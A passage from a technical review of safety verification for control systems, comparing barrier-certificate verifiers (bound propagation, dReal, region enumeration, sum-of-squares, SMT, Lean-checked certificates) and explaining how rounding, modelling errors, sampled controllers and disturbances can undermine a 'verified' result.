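The arrangement of the neurons can affect running time as much as their number does. On the aircraft problem, two layers of 64 neurons had only 15% more boundary regions than one layer of 128, but finding them took 69 times as long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that loose interval bounds are the cause. Such bounds leave more neurons undecided in each box, so the algorithm has to test many activation patterns that never occur. SEEV, the later algorithm that follows the boundary from one region to the next,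 avoids much of this work.

### Bound propagation against dReal

Vertovec and colleagues tested six problems with tanh networks on an older computer with an Intel i7-6700K processor, 16 GB of memory and a GTX 1060 graphics card. Both verifiers received the same trained networks. The cells in the table include those the verifier later split.

| Problem | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Cells | Bound propagation (seconds) | dReal (seconds) |
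|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 | 635 |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 | 1,820 |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 | timed out |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 | not applicable |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | not applicable |

Barrier 2 has an exponential and a squared sine in its dynamics. Barrier 3 uses the cubic system from Prajna's thesis, with an L-shaped obstacle and a disc. Barrier 4 is the aircraft problem again. In 2D-Control, a point with two inputs must avoid a disc. In Cart-Pole, a cart carrying a hinged pole must keep its position between −2 and 2, using a force of at most 10 newtons.

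Bound propagation certified all six networks. It was 383 times faster than dReal on Barrier 2 and 312 times faster on Barrier 3.

Dividing the times in the table by the number of cells separates the effect of network size from that of the number of state variables. The time per cell is between 0.7 and 1.6 milliseconds for every problem except Darboux, where it is 16 milliseconds. The Darboux network has about 15 times as many weights as a network with two layers of 64 neurons, so the time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

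Problems with more state variables needed more cells. Those with two variables needed between 1,432 and 9,142 cells, while Cart-Pole, with four, needed about 3 million, as many as a grid with 42 divisions per variable. With six variables and 40 divisions per variable, a grid would have about 4 billion cells and take about a month to compute at Cart-Pole's speed. This is an extrapolation, and a better choice of cells or tighter bounds could reduce the number considerably.

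### What the two experiments show together

Vertovec and colleagues do not compare their times with those of region enumeration because they consider the comparison not meaningful when their networks use tanh and the earlier ones use ReLU. Two pairs of results are still close enough to be informative.

On the Darboux system, each group verified a network with 512 neurons and about 66,000 weights. Region enumeration took 322 seconds for a ReLU network with two layers of 256 neurons, and bound propagation, run on the older computer, took 145 seconds for the tanh network. On the aircraft problem, both groups verified networks with two layers of 64 neurons. Region enumeration took 11,748 seconds and bound propagation took 25 seconds.

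The second gap is much larger, but the two verifiers were solving different problems. Region enumeration had to prove that every boundary state has a safe input. For bound propagation, Vertovec and colleagues built a fixed steering rule into the dynamics, the same one the 2023 experiment used for dReal, and used a narrower range of headings. But their condition had to hold wherever B ≥ 0, while region enumeration checks the derivative only where B = 0.

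In the earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh on the Darboux system, each with two layers of 32 neurons. They verified the ReLU network in 15 seconds with their own method, while dReal and Z3 failed to verify the other two in three hours. In the later experiment, bound propagation certified a tanh network eight times as large on the same system. The choice of verifier therefore had at least as much influence as the activation function, and the earlier failures are not good evidence that smooth activation functions are hard to verify.

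dReal's own times are also difficult to predict from the size of a network. It verified 128 tanh neurons in under 11 minutes on Barrier 2, yet it did not finish in three hours with 32 ReLU neurons in two layers on the Darboux system. The systems and the training differed. How narrowly a network satisfies its conditions also matters, because dReal has to use very small boxes wherever a condition is close to failing.

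### A fixed controller asks a different question

dReal usually needs a fixed controller, and this led to the false rejection of the 32-neuron aircraft network described earlier.

dReal returned the state (−0.20, 0, −0.73), where the first two numbers give the position and the third is the heading in radians. The aircraft is next to the obstacle, which has a radius of 0.2, and is flying away from it. The chosen controller sets

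u = −sin ψ + 3(x1 sin ψ + x2 cos ψ)/(0.5 + x1^2 + x2^2),

where ψ is the heading and u is the turning rate. At this state, u is about 1.41, and B falls at a rate of 1.30. With u = 0, B rises at a rate of 0.0095. B's rate of change is linear in u, so these two values determine its slope, which is about −0.93. Any u below about 0.01 therefore keeps B from falling.

The same paper's run-time table lists dReal as unfinished after six hours on a network of the same size, so the rejection probably comes from a different network or run. Either way, the aircraft times are for different checks. Region enumeration checks whether a safe input exists, while dReal checked whether a particular formula always supplies one.

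The two "not applicable" entries for dReal in the 2025 experiment similarly arise because 2D-Control and Cart-Pole leave the input free. Checking every corner of the input set would have removed this obstacle, and there are only four corners for 2D-Control and two for Cart-Pole. dReal might well have timed out on these queries too, but the experiment does not show whether it would have.

### Hardware and the choice of test problems

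Bound propagation ran on a graphics card and dReal does not use one, so the published times reflect differences in hardware as well as method. On Barrier 2, even if the card had made bound propagation 50 times faster, the check would have taken 83 seconds without it, still far less than dReal's 635. The graphics card probably mattered less in the 2023 experiment, because the method relies heavily on linear programs, which HiGHS solved on an ordinary processor.

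In both experiments, the people who developed the winning method also chose the problems, trained the networks and ran the competing software. Most of the problems were standard ones from earlier papers, which limited their ability to pick problems that favoured their method. Vertovec and colleagues added 2D-Control and Cart-Pole to demonstrate control inputs.

A specialised tool also has an advantage unrelated to selection. Region enumeration uses the fact that a ReLU network is affine on each region, whereas dReal accepts almost any formula and has to derive this structure from the formula it is given. The comparison is a fair guide for verifying ReLU networks, but a weaker guide to dReal's performance on other formulas, such as a short expression with a few sines.

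Both timing tables contain only valid barrier functions. Zhang and colleagues also tested two networks whose training they had stopped after a few rounds. Their method correctly rejected both, but they do not report how long this took. In a counterexample-guided loop, every check except the last finds a violation, so the time to find a violation can matter more than the time to prove a function valid. A verifier that proves valid functions quickly may not be the fastest at rejecting invalid ones.

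### Where sum-of-squares programming fits in

SOS programming is missing from both timing tables because it cannot check a neural network directly. Zhang and colleagues instead compared how long SOS programming and neural networks take to find a barrier function. They used the aircraft problem with a fixed controller and the SOSTOOLS software. The last column gives the volume of the set where B ≥ 0, so larger is better.

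| Barrier function | Time to find it (seconds) | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 7.4 | 16.1 |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| Polynomial, degree 6 | 19.9 | 31.4 |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 125 | 25.9 |
| Polynomial, degree 10 | 551 | 20.0 |
| Network, 32 neurons | 263 | 37.8 |

The network has the largest volume, and it took half as long to train as the polynomial of degree 10 took to find. The polynomial of degree 6 is a more useful comparison, because it covers 83% of the network's volume and took less than a thirteenth of the time. The search procedure looks for any valid certificate and does not try to make the set large, so the smaller volumes at degrees 8 and 10 do not mean that higher degrees are worse. A search that maximised the volume would find a set at least as large at degree 8 as at degree 6, because every polynomial of degree 6 is also available at degree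 8.

The times also cover different amounts of work, because an SOS program returns a proof with the polynomial, while a trained network still has to be verified. Verifying an aircraft network of the same size by region enumeration took another 7 seconds, so training was the slow step for this small network. But verifying one with two layers of 64 neurons took more than three hours.

A direct test of SOS against bound propagation would need a function that both can check, such as a polynomial B, but neither experiment included one. Two of the 2025 problems would suit such a test because they have polynomial dynamics and unsafe sets. Vertovec and colleagues cite a report that semidefinite methods cannot find a barrier function of degree below 6 for the Darboux system. With only two variables, degree 6 is still easy for an SDP solver. The Lie derivative then has degree 7, so the SOS condition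 needs polynomials of degree 8, and the Gram matrix has just 15 rows.

Results for the same dynamics may still not be comparable, as in Barrier 3. Prajna found a quartic certificate for this system in his thesis, with the disc as the only obstacle. Barrier 3 adds an L-shaped obstacle. At the state (0.5, 0.3), inside that obstacle, the quartic is about 8.4, so the state would wrongly be classified as safe. An SOS program would have to find a new polynomial before verification times could be compared.

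Polynomial functions also allow a comparison between SOS and SMT solvers. Zhang, Kazma and colleagues (2026) use both in *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems*. They study systems governed by both differential and algebraic equations, such as power networks, where the flows into and out of each node must balance. A state that breaks the algebraic equations cannot occur, so a verifier should ignore it. Both SOS programs and SMT formulas can include these algebraic equations directly.

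Zhang, Kazma and colleagues used a wind turbine model with three variables and one algebraic equation of degree 4. With a quadratic barrier function B and multipliers of degree 2, they used sum-of-squares (SOS) programs to prove that the certified set lies inside the safe set and that a suitable input exists at every state in the certified set. For neural networks and other non-polynomial functions, they use SMT solvers to look for violations. They warn that exact checks with SMT or mixed integer methods may not scale well even for polynomials.

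### Which quantity slows each method

The table combines these results with measurements and worst-case estimates from the work on each method. The times come from different computers and problems, so only the growth along each row is meaningful.

| Method | More state variables | Higher degree or more neurons | Nonlinear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | From 10 to 20 at degree 4: 4.2 to 1,807 seconds | From degree 4 to 6 with 10 variables: 8 times as many constraints | Requires polynomials, so others need lifting or approximation |
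| Z3 | From 6 to 8 with a linear B: 0.67 to 32 seconds per call | Eliminating a variable can square the degree; 20 ReLU neurons in one layer: over 3 hours | Polynomials and piecewise polynomials |
| dReal | Exponentially more boxes in the worst case | From 32 to 64 ReLU neurons: 1.3 seconds to over 3 hours | Accepts sines, exponentials and tanh |
| Mixed integer programming | Tested with up to 12 | Up to twice as many cases for each undecided neuron | Needs piecewise linear bounds |
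| Region enumeration | From 2 to 3 with 32 neurons: 20 to 436 regions | From 64 to 1,024 neurons in one layer: 2 to 108 seconds | ReLU networks only; nonlinear dynamics can require nonlinear programs |
| Bound propagation | From 2 to 4 with two layers of 64: 1,432 to 3 million cells | Time per cell roughly proportional to the number of weights | Accepts most common functions, with looser bounds |

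For SOS, having more variables makes a higher degree harder to handle, and vice versa. Extra neurons are the main difficulty for the SMT solvers and mixed integer programming, although Z3 also slows down sharply with more state variables.

The number of state variables affects both region enumeration and bound propagation, but in different ways. The number of regions depends on how many pieces the network has near its boundary, so enumeration can remain manageable for a small network even in a large state space. For example, it took 89 seconds for the spacecraft network, which has six state variables and three layers of 8 neurons. Bound propagation may need many cells even for a small network when the conditions hold by only a small margin.

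## How far can a "verified" answer be trusted?

A "verified" answer can be wrong because of an error in the verifier's arithmetic or in the model of the system. An arithmetic error makes the verifier accept inequalities that are false at some state. With a modelling error, the inequalities are true, but the real system does not obey the model's equations. More careful computation can remove arithmetic errors, but no verifier can detect a modelling error, because the model is its only information about the system.

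### Why a semidefinite solver's answer is approximate

An SOS proof needs a positive semidefinite Gram matrix that reproduces every coefficient of the polynomial. Most SDP solvers start from a positive semidefinite matrix that does not match the coefficients, such as the identity, and reduce the mismatch step by step. They stop when the mismatch is small, typically about 10^−8 (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017, *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*), so the result proves only that a slightly different polynomial is SOS.

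Such a small difference can make a solver accept a false inequality. The worked example needed a proof that 1 + x1^2 − 2 x1 x2 + x2^2 is nonnegative. If the coefficient −2 were −2.00000002 instead, the polynomial would equal 1 − 0.00000002t^2 at x1 = x2 = t, which is negative for t above about 7,071. A solver could still return the Gram matrix of the original polynomial, because the coefficients match to within 2 × 10^−8. This error would be harmless on a small bounded region, but if a polynomial is exactly zero at some state, even an error this small could make it negative.

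*Barrier Certificates Revisited* gives an example of a false certificate for a system with two variables. SOSTOOLS reported a feasibility ratio of 1.0 and no numerical errors, but a plot showed the vector field crossing the zero level of the barrier function towards the unsafe set. The paper reports from experience that errors grow with the size of the matrix and the degree of the polynomial.

Roux (2022), in a talk with the same title as the 2017 paper, gives an example from program verification. A loop replaces x1 with x1 x2 and then x2 with −x1, starting from any point in a disc of radius 1.5. An optimisation procedure returned the polynomial

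p = 1 + 2.46x1^2 + 2.46x2^2 − 2.46x1^2 x2^2 − 5 × 10^−7 (x1^4 + x2^4),

which should stay nonnegative throughout the run. At the starting point (1.06, 1.06), p is about 3.4. Three rounds later the state is about (−1.59, 1.59), and p is about −2.4. Roux also shows that a degree 6 invariant published by Adjé, Garoche and Magron in 2015 is wrong.

Besides rounding, the causes Roux lists include stopping early, poorly conditioned problems and problems where no solution has strictly positive eigenvalues. In *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, Monniaux (2009) found that translating polynomial inequalities into SDPs generally produces degenerate problems that numerical methods handle badly.

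### A margin on the smallest eigenvalue

One repair is to keep the approximate matrix Q and show that its error is too small to matter. Suppose that Q has s rows and reproduces each coefficient to within δ. Then there is an exact Gram matrix Q + E, where every entry of E is at most δ in absolute value. The eigenvalues of E lie between −sδ and sδ, so Q + E is positive semidefinite if the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least sδ.

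The worked example fails this test at first. Its Gram matrix has the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, and the test requires at least 3 × 10^−8 when s = 3 and δ = 10^−8. However, the inequality only has to hold where B = 1 − x1^2 − x2^2 is nonnegative. Subtracting ½B, with ½ as the multiplier, gives

½ + (3/2)x1^2 − 2 x1 x2 + (3/2)x2^2.

This polynomial's Gram matrix has eigenvalues ½, ½ and 5/2, so it passes easily. The user can also build such a margin into the SDP problem from the start, which Roux calls padding.

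The test itself must allow for rounding. Martin-Dorel and Roux use a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a matrix as R^T R and fails if this requires the square root of a negative number. A theorem by Siegfried Rump gives the extra margin needed in floating-point arithmetic. For matrices with up to 1,000 rows and entries of ordinary size, this margin is at most 10^−10, far less than the 10^−5 that sδ would require. The check takes little time compared with solving the SDP. Martin-Dorel and Roux proved the check correct in Coq, a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs, and made it run inside Coq.

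### Rational coefficients and symbolic checks

The margin test cannot accept a singular Gram matrix, even if the polynomial is SOS, but a check in exact arithmetic can. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when none of its principal minors (determinants of submatrices that keep the same rows and columns) is negative. The original matrix of the worked example passes this check, since it has integer entries and its principal minors are all 0 or 1. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) uses this criterion because it needs only addition and multiplication. The number of minors doubles with every extra row, so an exact factorisation is more practical for large matrices.

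Solvers return decimals, so the coefficients must be converted to fractions before the certificate can be checked exactly. In *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2011) start from an approximate barrier certificate and replace its coefficients with nearby fractions that have a bounded common denominator. They then refine the Gram matrices with Gauss–Newton iterations, convert the entries to fractions that satisfy the equations exactly, and check that the resulting matrices are positive semidefinite.

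In one of their examples, the solver returned a quartic whose first coefficients, −4.3296 and −1.2975, were rounded to −4113/950 and −1233/950. The coefficients of x^4 and y^4, around 10^−6, were rounded to zero. The final polynomial meets all the conditions exactly. The method can fail when the degree or the denominator limit is too small, or when no certificate with rational coefficients exists. Martin-Dorel and Roux add that exact calculations can become very slow as the denominators grow.

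A third repair is to check the final inequalities symbolically, without using the solver's matrices. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* does this with CADpsd, a specialised form of cylindrical algebraic decomposition. CADpsd usually takes a few seconds for polynomials of degree at most 6 in fewer than five variables. On a hybrid system with three variables, finding the certificate took 4.3 seconds and checking it took 20.5 seconds. Like cylindrical algebraic decomposition in general, CADpsd takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so it is least useful for the large problems where numerical errors are most likely.

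### What an "unsat" answer rests on

The user can check a "sat" answer by substituting the returned state into the formula, but has no such check for an "unsat" answer and must trust the code that simplified the formula, eliminated variables or split boxes. Z3 calculates exactly with polynomials and dReal rounds its intervals outwards, so rounding should not make either unsound, but a programming mistake could still produce a wrong answer.

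A proof object records the reasoning in small steps that a much simpler program can check against fixed rules, so less code has to be correct. An SOS identity is already a proof object, because a reader can check it by expanding 1 + (x1 − x2)^2 without knowing how the solver found it. For a proof by splitting boxes, the proof object would list each box and the bound that excludes it. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition is harder to record, since the checker must confirm that the cells cover the whole space and that no polynomial changes sign within a cell.

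Proof assistants such as Coq and Lean accept a theorem only after a small program, the kernel, has checked its proof. Martin-Dorel and Roux distinguish methods that do the whole computation inside the proof assistant from those that use a fast and possibly unsound solver to find a witness, then check only that witness in the proof assistant.

### Certificates checked with SMT solvers and Lean

LLM2Cert, a system by Cao and colleagues, combines SMT solvers with Lean and verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems. To build the problem set, Cao and colleagues collected 233 entries from earlier work and reduced them to 80 distinct systems. They then added 11 variants, for example with more variables or new input limits, and 14 new systems with five to ten variables. LLM2Cert succeeded on 66 of the 80 systems from the literature, 7 of the 11 variants and 8 of the 14 new systems. It solved 45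 of 54 safety problems and 7 of 13 problems that required a forward invariant set. The other problems concerned stability.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes the certificates and writes the Lean proofs. It cannot change the statement to be proved, and the system rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or an unapproved assumption. The formal statement must still match the original problem, because Lean would accept a correct proof about the wrong equations.

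Most of the 24 failures provide little information about the candidates. Ten runs ended when a call for a Lean proof timed out or the total time ran out, and six produced no usable candidate. In three of the 24 runs, the system had also confirmed that a candidate violated one of the conditions.

A "verified" answer may depend on conditions that only SMT solvers checked. SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 conditions for the 81 certificates, including all those for the 41 polynomial systems, and Lean proved the other 43. Lean also checked the theorems that these conditions imply stability or safety. Using Lean for every condition was slower and less successful. With up to 15 minutes per condition, it verified 64 of the 81 certificates, taking 579 seconds on average for each success. SMT solvers alone verified 59, with an average of 3.7 seconds.

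Cao and colleagues also ran earlier tools and rechecked the certificates those tools had accepted, without tolerances or excluded regions. The first column of numbers shows how many systems each tool could handle.

| Method | Systems | Accepted by the tool | Accepted after the strict recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning with SMT | 7 | 1 | 0 |
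| Polynomial network with SOS | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Four of the eight lost certificates ended in a delta-sat answer, which does not settle whether they are valid. The other four came from the SOS method, whose original check used floating-point arithmetic. The recheck of bound propagation used the same method, so it provides no independent evidence about rounding.

### Rounding in neural network verifiers

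Graphics processors often use single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, 10^8 − 1 rounds to 10^8, so a program that computes (10^8 − 1) − 10^8 gets 0 instead of −1. A verifier checking that the result is nonnegative would wrongly accept it. For numbers around 1, the errors are closer to 10^−7, and a margin of 0.001 would usually cover them. But a guarantee requires the program to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

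Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained robust image classifiers and found images that contradicted the answers of complete verifiers. The contradictions arose because the verifiers, which would be exact in real arithmetic, did not account for floating-point error. The images were not natural test images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations within the certified distance of unaltered test images. It proposes interval arithmetic as a repair.

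Both attacks searched for rare errors in image classifiers, so they do not measure how often barrier verification fails. But a synthesis loop creates a similar risk, because it keeps proposing functions until the verifier accepts one. A barrier certificate for a fixed controller does not have to run on the robot, so the only rounding that can make the proof wrong is the verifier's. If the controller is a network, or uses B to choose the control input, rounding on the robot matters too.

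Mixed integer solvers also allow tolerances, typically accepting a variable as 0 if it is within about 10^−5 of 0. In the encoding of a ReLU, the output z must satisfy z ≤ ua, where u is an upper bound on the neuron's input and a is a binary variable that is 0 when the neuron is off. If u is fixed at 10^9, a value of a = 10^−5 lets a neuron that should be off produce an output of 10,000. If u = 3, the output is at most 0.00003. Such an error usually makes the solver report a false violation, and substituting the reported point into the original conditions exposes it. The solver can also produce a false proof if rounding makes a lower bound too high and it discards a subproblem containing a real violation.

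Producing proofs can also catch these errors. When a linear subproblem has no solution, a checker can confirm this in exact arithmetic using the multipliers from Farkas' lemma. Marabou, an SMT-based verifier for ReLU networks, can record such proofs. For bound propagation, Cao and colleagues cite recent work in Lean that formalises neural networks and checks bounds for learned controllers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified robustness certifier and a mixed integer method designed to be sound for floating-point networks. A barrier verifier would also need proofs for its bounds on the gradient and the dynamics.

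### Outside the domain and beyond the input limits

Even a proof checked in Lean covers only the states included in its statement. For example, suppose the system x' = 1 is checked on the domain from 0 to 1, and every x ≥ 2 is unsafe. The constant function B = 1 passes every check inside the domain, but the state leaves the domain and becomes unsafe. Cao and colleagues therefore define safety to mean that no trajectory reaches the unsafe set while it remains in the domain. To remove this restriction, the verifier must also prove that the set where B ≥ 0 lies inside the domain, as Cao and colleagues require for forward invariance.

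A verified answer also depends on the input limits being correct. For x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the function B = 1 − x^2 is valid because u = −1 stops the state at x = 1. If a worn motor can only reach u = −0.95, the velocity at x = 1 is 0.05, and the state leaves the set where B ≥ 0.

Errors in the estimated state can have the same effect. The controller u = −x keeps that system safe if its estimate of x is exact. At x = 1, an estimate of 0.98 gives u = −0.98 and a velocity of 0.02, which pushes x above 1. Even the full input u = −1 cannot then bring the state back.

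### Continuous proofs and discrete controllers

The usual barrier conditions assume that the controller can change its input at every instant, but a digital controller holds each input until the next update. Suppose x is a vehicle's distance to an obstacle and x' = u. With B = x and alpha(B) = γB, the fastest approach the condition allows is u = −γx. In continuous time, the distance never reaches zero. If the controller holds the input for T seconds, the distance becomes x(1 − γT). With T = 0.05, γ = 10 halves the distance at each step, but γ = 30 makes it negative, which means the vehicle has hit the obstacle.

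A margin can account for the delay. If the derivative expression falls at a rate of at most K while the input is constant, requiring it to be at least KT at each update keeps it nonnegative until the next one. If an estimation error can change the expression by at most e, the controller needs an extra margin of e. The proof is valid only if K and e are guaranteed bounds, so a numerical estimate like that of Chaubey and colleagues is not enough.

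Another option is to verify the discrete steps directly. If F maps the state at one update to the state at the next, the condition is that B(F(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0. This proves safety at the update times, but the state could still enter and leave an unsafe region between them.

### Robust and stochastic conditions

Robust barrier conditions allow for a bounded error in the dynamics. Let the true system be x' = f(x) + w, where the length of w is at most ε. The worst disturbance lowers the Lie derivative by ε times the length of ∇B, so the verifier can require

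∇B·f − ε|∇B| ≥ 0

on the boundary, with a nonzero gradient there. In the worked example, the Lie derivative is at least 1 on the unit circle and the gradient has length 2. The same B therefore remains valid for every disturbance of length up to ½. For the system x1' = x2, x2' = −x1 − x2, the Lie derivative is zero at (1, 0), so the same B tolerates no outward disturbance at all.

Like SOS programs, the other methods can treat the disturbance as extra variables, although this makes the problem larger. The guarantee then depends on the bound ε, which engineers must get from tests or knowledge of the machine. A larger ε covers more model error but rules out more barrier functions.

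Some disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, have no useful upper limit, so stochastic methods bound the probability of failure instead of ruling it out. Let V be a nonnegative function that is at least 1 on the unsafe set. If V starts at no more than v and its expected value rises by at most c per time step, the probability of reaching the unsafe set within N steps is at most v + cN. With v = 0.01, c = 0.001 and N = 100, the bound is 0.11.

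Amorese and Lahijanian's bounds and Xue's finite-time conditions give probabilistic guarantees of this kind. They assume a distribution for the noise instead of an exact model. The calculated probability may be too optimistic if real disturbances are larger than assumed, or if successive disturbances are correlated but the model treats them as independent. LLM2Cert does not yet cover systems with random disturbances, which Cao and colleagues list as future work.
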